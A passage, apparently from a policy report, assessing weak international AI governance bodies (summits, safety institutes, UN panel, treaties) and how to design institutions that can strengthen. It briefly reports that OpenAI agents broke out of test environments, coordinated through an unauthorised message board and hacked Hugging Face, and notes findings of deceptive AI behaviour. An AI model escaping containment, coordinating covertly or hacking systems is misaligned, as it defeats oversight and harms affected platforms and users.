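The drift had at least one identifiable effect. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks and to discuss them in Paris, but the Paris summit produced none. Agreement on thresholds is the third phase of Belfield's staged plan, so the plan stalled at the point where governments would have made their first substantial public commitment. It is hard to blame the weakness of the summits for this, because the US government that took office in January 2025 did not want such an agreement.

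The companies' promises in Seoul had a more encouraging result. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. Each framework was supposed to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and what it would do to stay below it. Most published one, though some missed the deadline. In September 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires large developers of frontier models to publish such a framework and follow it, with fines for violations.

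The Seoul promises probably made that law easier to pass, because most of the companies it covers were already doing roughly what it required. This fits the experiments in which companies' announcements raised support for a law requiring the same practice. But Californian legislators had been trying to regulate frontier AI since early 2024, before the Seoul summit, so they might have passed a similar law without the promises. The binding duty also comes from a state law, not an international one.

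The International AI Safety Report also came out of Bletchley. Governments asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead this review of the science, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, which does similar work for a much larger group of countries. This is the clearest case so far of an informal AI process training people for a more formal one, although the UN panel is also weak.

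There is little sign that the summits used up effort that would otherwise have gone into a treaty. They take two or three days of a leader's time every nine months or so. In the autumn of 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the UN General Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Most of that rise must be due to AI becoming vastly more capable in those years. But if summits had left leaders feeling that someone else was dealing with AI, fewer of them would presumably have mentioned it.

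### The safety institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each announced a national AI safety institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. Nine countries and the EU, but not China, launched a network of such bodies in San Francisco in November 2024.

Within about a year of the launch, both of the leading institutes and the network itself had new names.

| Original name | New name | Date of change |
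|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute (Britain) | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute (United States) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |

The two national changes are less similar than they look. The British institute dropped bias and freedom of speech to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. This narrowed its mandate without weakening it on the risks that a strong international agency would probably deal with first. The American institute kept some of the same testing work, but it must now also protect American technology from foreign rules that the government considers burdensome. That is an odd task for a member of a network meant to lead to international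 rules.

Neither change required a treaty amendment or the consent of other members. National governments own these bodies and can redirect them in a day. The network is therefore far from locked in, and a staged plan that relies on it is vulnerable to each member's next election. Chesterman notes that by mid-2026, cybersecurity worries following Anthropic's release of its Claude Mythos Preview model were beginning to change the American attitude, so the mandate could change back.

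Of the bodies here, the institutes have built the most capacity of the kind inspectors would need. In the network's first joint exercise, staff from Britain, Singapore and the United States tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to see whether their results matched and where differences in method changed them. Later rounds added more languages and tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Europe's air pollution monitoring programme began in much the same way, by checking that instruments in different countries gave consistent readings.

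The comparison does not hold for access, because Meta had published the model and the testers could run it without permission. To test unreleased models, the institutes mostly depend on agreements with companies. Belfield's first two phases have largely happened among the network's members, but they give no one the power that the later phases require.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI is the only international agreement on AI so far written as a binding treaty. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its members negotiated the convention with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan, and opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention requires states to make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of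 law throughout their use.

The treaty is not yet binding. Eighteen countries and the EU had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. It takes effect only after five states ratify it, including at least three members of the Council. Eighteen months without a ratification is slow but not extraordinary, since the Vienna Convention on ozone took more than three years to enter into force.

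Even in force, the convention would be only partly strong by the definition used here. Members would report to a regular conference, but nobody could inspect or penalise them. They would have to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies working on those authorities' behalf. For other companies, each state could choose between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise, because the United States had pressed during the negotiations to leave private companies out.

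A state could therefore join the convention without imposing much on the companies that build frontier models. The EU, the convention's biggest signatory, plans to carry it out mainly through the existing AI Act, so it expects to change little. The convention also exempts national security activities.

The convention is the best candidate for lock-in among these bodies. Once it takes effect, every party will have to accept any amendment. A government that later wanted firm duties for companies would probably find it easier to negotiate a separate protocol. None of this has been tested, because the convention is not yet in force.

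No government seems to have refused a stronger AI treaty because the Council of Europe's AI convention exists. That is weak evidence, since there has been no stronger treaty to refuse. Negotiating the convention took officials' time from 2022 to 2024. But most of those officials worked on human rights law, and it is not obvious that they would otherwise have been designing inspections of data centres.

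### Why the UN's advisers did not recommend an agency

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body of 39 experts from governments, companies and universities. By then, several prominent people, including the head of OpenAI, had called for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), instead proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a few other modest measures.

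The advisory body rejected an agency only for the time being. It wrote that governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if AI's risks became more serious and more concentrated. Chesterman, the body's principal researcher, saw a lack of appetite and money for one that year.

Most governments also had no experience to build on. The advisers found that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while at least a hundred states had joined none. An agency founded in 2024 would have had to either limit itself to rich countries or persuade a hundred newcomers to accept inspections of a technology they had barely discussed.

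The advisers' reasoning is close to that of Abbott and Snidal, who expect governments to learn more before they commit further. The advisers leave open who should judge when the risks have become serious enough to justify an agency. The new scientific panel is the natural choice, but governments told it not to recommend policy.

### The mandate of the UN panel and the Global Dialogue

Minkara, in an account for the UN's information centre in Washington, says the panel came directly from the advisory body's recommendation. Governments accepted the idea in September 2024, in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact, and spent most of the following year negotiating the details. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution of 26 August 2025, then founded two bodies.

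The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They must disclose conflicts of interest. Each year they write one summary of existing research, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add short briefs on particular topics. They have no right to demand information from companies or governments.

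The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and other organisations. It lasts up to two days and is held alongside another UN conference, alternately in Geneva and New York. Safe AI is one of its seven subjects, which also include human rights, open-source software and the gaps between rich and poor countries. Two Co-Chairs summarise each meeting. The UN has to support both bodies from existing resources, topped up by voluntary contributions.

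Governments narrowed this mandate while drafting it. The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the earlier Compact. The 17 July draft limited all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to that domain, and the limit stayed in the final text. Removing a subject in this way is one of the warning signs from Dimitrov's cases, but governments may have left out military uses because they already discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere. The boundary is still awkward, because a model that can break into a hospital's computers can probably break into an army's.

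The resolution includes two steps that could lead to stronger governance. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The General Assembly may then decide whether to continue the two bodies' terms of reference when it reviews the Compact, during the session that begins in September 2027. It does not have to, and neither body gains new powers if governments fail to agree. The Forum on Forests had a similar clause, and governments used it mainly to postpone the question.

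### How governments voted

The UN General Assembly's record shows that it adopted the resolution without a vote. Iraq spoke for the developing countries of the G77 and China. Its delegate warned that the bloc's "considerable flexibility" did not mean giving up its demand for help in building AI capacity, according to the UN's summary of that day's debate, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The European Union cared more about the Panel's independence and about letting companies and campaigners into the Dialogue.

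The consensus had broken down six months later, when the Assembly met in February 2026 to appoint the 40 experts. The United States insisted on a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected only to the Russian expert. The other 72 members did not vote.

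The United States objected to the experts' appointments but could not stop them, because the Assembly decides by majority. However, the Assembly cannot make the United States listen to the experts.

The United States, the strongest opponent of binding rules, tried to keep a harmless UN scientific panel on AI from starting. An American diplomat told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported. If the panel were one of Dimitrov's decoys, the United States would have supported it.

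In September 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned against letting international dialogue turn into global governance. He evidently takes seriously the idea that a weak body can prepare the way for a stronger one. His opposition counts against the suspicion that governments hostile to binding rules are using the Panel to avoid them, though it doesn't prove that weak bodies can lead to stronger ones.

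A closer match for pre-emption came from outside the UN. In June 2026 the United States used a meeting of Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries concerned with the supply of AI chips and materials, to launch a Declaration on AI Opportunity. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the administration rejected a global framework and offered partnerships among free-market economies instead. The United States was using a weak arrangement to draw other governments away from a stronger one. Its main argument, though, was that governments should not approach AI primarily through restriction, and it would surely have refused a binding framework even if Pax Silica had not existed.

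China, by contrast, is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). When the Assembly appointed the Panel, China's delegate asked that the Panel make capacity-building a core issue. Many developing countries want the same, for good reasons. If the Panel follows that advice closely, it could spend less time on the dangers of frontier models, and its purpose would shift even though its mandate had not changed.

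### The first report and the first meeting

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The Panel's 40 members wrote it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to the economy and human rights, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may be too late if they wait until the evidence is clear.

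Bengio was blunter in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He said that because researchers keep finding deceptive behaviour in AI, science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement suggests that the panel can still alarm people even though it is not allowed to prescribe policy.

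The Panel can also work quickly. In July 2026 a group of AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Panel had issued a brief on the incident by the time the General Assembly opened in September. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, takes years to produce its main reports. Speed is useful for a body that covers AI, but the Panel has no investigators, so it had to rely on what others had disclosed.

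The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. For many of the hundred states outside the older initiatives, it was probably the first large meeting on AI governance at which they had a seat.

Guterres used the Dialogue to argue for something stronger. In a United Nations transcript, a speaker on the second day recalls him asking for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. The Co-Chairs' 18-page summary, published two months later, is milder. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two of the summary's four areas of agreement are that AI could do a great deal for development and that access to it is very unequal,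 neither of which any government was likely to object to.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the underlying problem is universal inclusion, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, civil society groups that attended the first meeting called it a welcome beginning and asked for more from the second, which is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The President of the General Assembly appointed the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as Co-Chairs in October 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Co-Chairs have about six months to find common understandings that 193 governments can accept.

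The Dialogue has not kept AI out of the UN Security Council. On 23 September 2026, France brought frontier AI to the Council, which can make decisions that bind every UN member. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. But the meeting was only a briefing, and the United States can veto the Council's binding decisions.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted governments to agree on common testing standards and ways to verify what models can do. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global safety standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press). Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance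 structure". Nobody in these exchanges seems to have argued that the Panel and the Dialogue made new standards unnecessary. Miliband's plan suggests that governments that want stronger standards will pursue them in another forum.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six days after that meeting, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord is a domestic arrangement, not an international body, but it belongs in this comparison because these companies build most of the world's leading models, so a promise made in Washington can affect other countries as much as an agreement among governments.

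The timing was surprising because Trump had called for leaving AI "exactly where it is" only days earlier. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his stance even with that of Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

In December, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made more specific promises. They agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

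A deadline and an auditor are firmer than a statement of principle, and they came within about nine weeks, but both are still voluntary. The timing is also awkward, because the companies are due to hire auditors before the government has settled the minimum standards for the controls that auditors might check. Much will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they may see and whether they publish anything.

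An earlier White House arrangement shows that voluntary promises can lead to legal duties, and that those duties can disappear. In July 2023, seven companies promised President Biden that they would test their models before release and share information about risks. That October, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

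It is harder to establish whether the administration regards the accord as a substitute for binding rules. It refused global rules and accepted voluntary promises at home in the same month, as critics of weak measures would predict, but it was refusing global rules well before the accord existed. At least in public, Anthropic and OpenAI have not treated voluntary promises as enough, since their chiefs had just asked the Security Council for real controls. A better test will come when legislators or other governments propose binding duties for the same companies. If opponents respond that the accord already covers the subject, they will be using it to pre-empt binding rules.

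### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held one official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation describes the agreement on incidents as narrow.

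Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account mentioned keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks.

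If Bessent's account is right, the two countries' commitment has widened in two years from nuclear weapons to military decisions generally. The newer commitment is less certain, because the earlier one appeared in official statements and nobody has published this one. It would be a weak basis for later inspections, since only one side has described it.

The dialogue does include both of the governments that matter most. In most of the other bodies, many governments agree but at least one of those two is absent or opposed. The incident channel could also help each side learn whether the other reports accidents promptly and accurately, which it now has to guess. The channel is only a few months old, so there is no record of its use.

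Talks between Washington and Beijing could also work against broader agreements. If the two governments can settle matters between themselves, they have less need of a UN body, and other governments may wait to see what they decide. So far this is only a possibility. Kratsios rejected a global structure on the ground that it would constrain AI, not because the two countries were already talking.

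### The answers so far

In the table, "not clearly" means the public record contains no good example. Officials rarely explain in public why they did not pursue something, and most of these bodies are too new to have obstructed other efforts.

| Body | Has its mandate changed? | Has it drawn effort from stronger options? | Has a government cited it against something stronger? | What capacity has it built? |
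|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI and OECD | Yes, by merger in 2024; still no binding powers | Possibly delayed a worldwide scientific panel | Not clearly | Definitions now used in binding law; a company reporting scheme |
| AI summits | Yes, drifted from safety to investment and access | Not clearly; plans for risk thresholds lapsed | Not clearly | The International AI Safety Report; company safety frameworks |
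| Network of safety institutes | Yes; Britain's narrowed to security, the American one moved towards industry | Not clearly | Not clearly | Testing staff and shared methods, but no compulsory access |
| Council of Europe convention | No; unanimity needed once in force | Some negotiators' time | Not clearly | A treaty text, with no ratifications by March 2026 |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | No; possible review from September 2027 | Not clearly; the Security Council took up AI anyway | No good example; the United States opposed both bodies | Fast scientific reports; a forum that 163 countries attended |
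| White House accord | Yes, auditors and deadlines added, still voluntary | Too early to know | Not clearly | Company safety teams and auditors due by the end of 2026 |
| US–China dialogue | Possibly widened in November 2026, but not in writing | Too early to know | Not clearly | A channel for AI incidents |

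## When a weak start pays and how to design one that can grow

The first AI bodies are too new for us to know whether they delay a stronger one, but we can use simple arithmetic to work out how long a delay would have to be to outweigh the good they do.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a weak body produces benefits worth *v* a year until a strong institution replaces it, and the strong one then produces benefits worth *V* a year forever. The strong one arrives at a yearly rate *q*, so the average wait is 1/*q* years, or ten years at a rate of 0.10. A discount rate *r* reduces the value of later benefits to account for both impatience and the risk that action comes too late, for instance because a disaster happens first.

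Starting with the weak body is then worth

(*v* + *qV*/*r*) / (*r* + *q*)

Here *V*/*r* is the value of having the strong institution from today onwards. Each year of the weak body brings *v* plus a chance *q* of gaining *V*/*r*. Dividing by *r* + *q* adds up these yearly amounts, with later years counting less because they are discounted and because the strong institution is more likely to have arrived by then. The same formula gives the value of holding out with no weak body if *v* is zero and *q* is the yearly chance of getting the strong institution in that case, which may be higher or lower.

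As an invented example, suppose *V* is 100, *r* is 0.1, and the rate without a weak body is 0.10. Holding out is then worth 500. A weak body worth 5 a year raises the total to 525 if it doesn't change the rate. It is better than holding out as long as the rate stays above 0.09, which means an average wait of less than about eleven years, compared with ten without it. For a body worth 20 a year, the threshold falls to 0.06, or a wait of nearly 17 years.

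In general, a weak body can lower the rate by up to (*r* + *q*₀) × *v*/*V* before it does net harm, where *q*₀ is the rate without it. The table shows this limit for three starting points.

| Rate without a weak body | Average wait | Lowest acceptable rate if the body is worth 5 a year | Lowest acceptable rate if it is worth 20 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 years | 0.014 | Pays even if the strong institution never comes |
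| 0.10 | 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 0.30 | 3 years | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Governments lose little by settling for a weak institution when a strong one is a remote prospect. A body worth 5 a year is still worth creating if it cuts the rate by no more than 30 percent in the first row, but no more than 7 percent in the last. The worst time to settle for a forum is therefore when governments are nearly ready for a treaty, as they might be just after a disaster.

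Greater urgency also strengthens the case for a weak body, provided that body does some good straight away. If *r* is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the limits in the middle row fall to 0.08 and 0.02. But a weak body that does no good of its own is only worth having if it speeds up the strong one.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the rate *q* is constant. If Pierson is right about increasing returns, *q* may fall as people get used to the weak body. If weak bodies are way stations to stronger ones, as Abbott and Snidal suggest, *q* would rise. A crisis could multiply *q* for a few months.

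The model also assumes that the strong institution is equally good whether or not a weak one comes first, and that it lasts forever. Years of practice with a weak institution might produce a better strong one, and the World Trade Organization's appeals body shows that a strong one can stop working. A weak body could also change *r*, because if its tests prevented a disaster, governments would have more time to agree on something stronger.

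Nobody can measure *q* precisely enough to decide close cases. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a rate of 0.09 from one of 0.10 would require about 1,400 strong institutions that followed a weak start and about 1,400 that did not. Distinguishing 0.06 from 0.10 would require about 60 of each. Laurens and colleagues found only 85 environmental treaties that had ever gained a protocol.

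Designers can still try to raise *v*, *q* or both. Cihon and colleagues name sunset clauses, periodic renegotiation and modular expansion as ways to keep an institution adaptable. Negotiators of other treaties have tried these and several other methods.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a body on a set date unless its members renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had a similar provision, which required members to meet after 25 years and decide by majority how long to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, but governments without nuclear weapons got promises in return, including one to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Negotiators finished that treaty, but it has never taken effect. Since 1995 those governments have had no renewal date to use in bargaining.

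An expiry date can raise *q* in this way because members have to decide whether to renew the body, and supporters of stronger rules can ask for something in exchange for their vote. The risk is that the body may end. In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria and gave it a one-year mandate. The team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed its renewal. Without the expiry date, Russia would have needed other countries' votes to shut the team down.

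Sunset clauses therefore suit bodies that a majority can renew. They also suit bodies whose yearly benefit is small, since less is lost if renewal fails. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, which models climate agreements, gives some theoretical support for short-lived agreements. In its model, broad, shallow and short-lived agreements leave everyone better off than narrow, deep and long-lived ones.

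### Scheduled reviews

A review date alone does little, as the Forum on Forests showed. The Montreal Protocol on ozone requires more. At least every four years, its members must assess whether their limits are adequate, after convening expert panels at least a year beforehand. Ministers therefore meet with fresh evidence, a duty to consider it and the power to change the limits. This raises *q* fairly easily, though governments can still use the next review as a reason to do nothing now.

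A review can also weaken the rules. Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, distinguishes flexibility that lets members change the whole institution from flexibility that lets one state depart from its rules, such as an escape clause. The first kind makes sense when all members face the same uncertainty, as governments do about how capable AI will become. Thompson tested this by examining what governments asked for in the climate negotiations and why. Uncertainty explained the flexibility in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol fairly well, but the flexibility that governments added later owed more to self-interest and bargaining power. After the United States rejected the protocol, it could not take effect without Russia, and in 2001 Russia got its allowance for carbon absorbed by managed forests nearly doubled.

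The members with the most to lose from strict rules will also attend a review of an AI treaty, and could use it to push for weaker rules. One safeguard would be to let a majority tighten the rules but require more votes to loosen them.

### A list of protocols to negotiate

Framework conventions usually don't specify what their protocols should cover. Villalobos and Maas propose that an AI convention list protocols its members must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, while leaving them free to add others. That would stop opponents from spending years arguing over whether to start negotiations.

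A treaty that commits its members to negotiate further rules later can work well. The Cartagena Protocol on genetically modified organisms required its members to start developing rules on liability for damage at their first meeting, in 2004, and to try to finish within four years. They took six, adopting the rules in 2010. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, adopted in 1989, also called for a protocol on liability. Its members adopted one in 1999, but 25 years later it still lacked the ratifications it needed to take effect.

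A duty to negotiate does not oblige anyone to agree to or ratify the result, so the effect on *q* is probably modest. Founders also have to bargain over what goes on the list, and a reluctant state may refuse to join a convention that lists inspections even as a topic for later.

### Amendment without unanimity

Consensus rules give the least willing member control over a mandate, and a majority rule reduces that control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which runs inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, can decide by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. In June 2018, after the Russian veto on Syria, its members voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who had used chemical weapons there. Russia voted against the decision but could not block it, and members did not have to amend the convention.

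Many amendments fail simply because governments never get round to accepting them. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, had this problem with its main safety treaty. Amendments took effect only after two thirds of the parties had accepted them, and none of those adopted between 1966 and 1973 reached that threshold. A new treaty in 1974 introduced tacit acceptance, under which a technical amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the parties, or from parties that together own at least half of the world's merchant fleet. A similar rule would probably have brought the 1999 amendment on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board into force, because most of the governments that have not accepted it did not oppose it.

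Tacit acceptance helps much less against determined opponents, because members still have to adopt an amendment before the period for objections begins. In April 2025 IMO members agreed on a fuel standard for ships and a price on their greenhouse gas emissions. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), a group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked the formal launch later that year. The American government had threatened tariffs and other penalties against countries that supported the plan, and members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year.

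In December 2026, IMO member states approved a weaker text but again put off adopting it, although most countries backed the core design (World Resources Institute, *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, 2026). Some delegations had also begun to argue that any scheme with compulsory payments falls outside the relevant part of the treaty (Ship & Bunker, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85*, 2026). An AI body that tried to add inspections to a testing mandate could face the same objection.

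Easy amendment also makes joining riskier, because other members could later impose rules that a government dislikes. A cautious government may therefore stay out or demand the right to opt out, which the IMO's rules allow.

### Triggers that add powers

A treaty can include powers that take effect only when a specified event occurs. When oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, they agreed to cut demand and share oil if the group's supplies fell by 7 percent. The agency's staff decide whether supplies have fallen that far. If they have, the measures start unless a large majority of governments votes to stop them, so no single government can block them.

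For AI, a trigger might give inspectors access to data centres once an agreed test shows that a model can carry out a serious attack without help. Governments that refuse inspectors today might agree to admit them later in a situation they consider unlikely. If so, the trigger raises *q* most in the years when a strong institution would matter most.

The hard parts are choosing a trigger event that will not go out of date and deciding who confirms that it has happened. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, someone would have had to decide within days whether the incident counted as a trigger. Governments can also choose not to use a trigger they have. In 1979, when the Iranian revolution cut oil supplies, the International Energy Agency did not activate its oil-sharing system, although Sweden asked it to.

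### The hybrid convention

Villalobos and Maas combine several of these ideas in their hybrid convention, which pairs a framework with firm duties. They suggest firm bans on advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that might pursue goals their makers did not intend, or that would be very easy to misuse. If governments would not let an international body check compliance at first, the convention could set up a basic verification system, which the regular conference of members could develop without a new protocol.

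The Basel Convention is their example of a hybrid. It had a firm rule from the time it took effect in 1992, which required exporters of hazardous waste to get the receiving country's consent. Later additions came slowly. In 1995, members adopted an amendment banning exports from rich countries to poorer ones, but it took effect only in 2019.

A treaty's conference can also build up enforcement by itself, as happened under the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species. The convention does not explicitly give anyone the power to punish a member, but since the 1980s its members have used their meetings and a standing committee to recommend that everyone suspend wildlife trade with countries that break the rules. They could do this because each already controlled its own imports. Members of an AI convention could likewise restrict access to their markets or to shared AI benefits, both of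 which Villalobos and Maas want to make conditional on compliance.

A hybrid raises *v* immediately, and its conference gives it a better chance of growing. But it requires states to agree on something firm at the outset. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in which every member supported "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and a growing view among governments and experts that some uses should be illegal. Support for that phrase is weak evidence that the United States and China would accept the same ban, let alone inspectors to enforce it.

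### Starting with a small group

The main alternative is to begin with strong rules and few members. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) argues that agreements which start small and admit others over time tend to end up deeper than those that start with nearly everyone. Downs's comparison of environmental agreements fits this argument, since the small, strong ones scored higher and also grew.

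Their reasoning rests on a trade-off between breadth (how many states join) and depth. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains it with eleven countries that want to pollute by different amounts and vote on a single level for all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that country 1 wants to emit 10 units, country 2 wants to emit 20, and so on up to 110, and that a simple majority sets a ceiling.

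| Members | Ceiling | Total cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| All eleven countries | 60 | 150 |
| Countries 1 to 5 only | 30 | 30 |

The small group's rule is twice as strict but achieves a fifth as much, because its members are not the main polluters. The comparison changes once countries can refuse to join. If countries 7 to 11 stayed out of the broad treaty, a ceiling of 60 would require nothing of the remaining six, who would have to start over as a small group.

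Gilligan argues that the trade-off arises only when every member must follow the same rule. If each can accept a different duty, admitting a reluctant state does not weaken the others' duties. The Kyoto Protocol gave countries different emission targets, and the founders of the world trade system admitted India, then one of the most protectionist countries. Many AI duties could also vary. For example, countries with frontier developers could accept inspections while others report large chip purchases. A ban on a dangerous kind of system is harder to vary by country, so the trade-off still applies.

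Agreements that give countries different duties take longer to negotiate than uniform ones. But *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, by Thompson and Verdier, argues that a uniform offer has to satisfy the country that needs the most to join, so it gives all the others more than they need. If nine countries would join for a benefit worth 1 and a tenth needs 10, a uniform offer must provide 100 in total, while separate offers need to provide only 19. Separate deals can require many negotiations, however, since 100 countries form 4,950 pairs. Thompson and Verdier conclude that the uniform part of an agreement is likely to be shallow, and that deeper commitments come from making side deals with the countries that are hardest to satisfy or from leaving them out. Nuclear non-proliferation combined a general treaty with American promises to defend particular allies. For frontier AI,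 the hardest countries to satisfy are probably the United States and China, so a broad treaty might need only one or two side deals.

Studies disagree about whether strong provisions deter states from joining treaties. Spilker and Koubi examined decisions by 162 countries on 220 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2000 and found that states were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties. *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2017) examined treaty features separately and found that specific obligations reduced participation but monitoring and enforcement did not. Offers of assistance and procedures for settling disputes increased participation. If the same holds for AI, founders could include inspection early and set the exact limits later. However, environmental monitoring rarely involves anything as sensitive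 as a company's unreleased models.

### If a leading AI power stays out

A small group of countries can achieve a lot if it accounts for most of the activity it wants to control. The Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community, but according to Gilligan they accounted for 82 percent of the world's CFC consumption. An AI agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers, and one without China would leave out their main rivals. Countries outside the agreement would benefit from the members' caution without being cautious themselves, and developers might move their riskiest work there.

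Members could pressure an outsider by withholding chips or access to their markets. This is easier if the United States belongs to the group, as Belfield's plan assumes. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control important steps in making advanced chips, but if the United States stayed out, they would have to use that control against an ally that most of them rely on for defence. The shipping vote shows how Washington might respond.

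An excluded power may also build a rival group. Villalobos and Maas describe a possible split between an American-led treaty on model safety, written to avoid slowing its members down, and a Chinese-led one that attracts poorer countries with shared benefits. Something similar has happened with cybercrime. The Council of Europe drew up a convention in 2001 and invited countries outside it to join, but India declined, partly because it had not helped negotiate the text. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate cybercrime convention, which Russia had first proposed.

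Waiting for the reluctant power also has drawbacks. Cihon and colleagues recall that negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without Senate approval. The United States has since left it twice. For military AI, they mention another approach: splitting the subject into separate treaties on matters such as testing standards and liability, so that major powers can join at least some.

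A strong treaty without a leading power does less good than a full one, so it is best valued as another kind of first step. If it were worth 40 a year in the earlier example, it would be worth starting with even if it cut the rate at which the full treaty arrives from 0.10 to just above 0.02. A forum worth 5 leaves far less room for error. A small group with a strong treaty therefore looks like the better start wherever enough capable states are willing to form one. But if new members gain a veto when they join, the group may lose its ability to go further as it grows, a danger that *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises about the world trade system. Founders could prevent this by keeping majority rules for later members.

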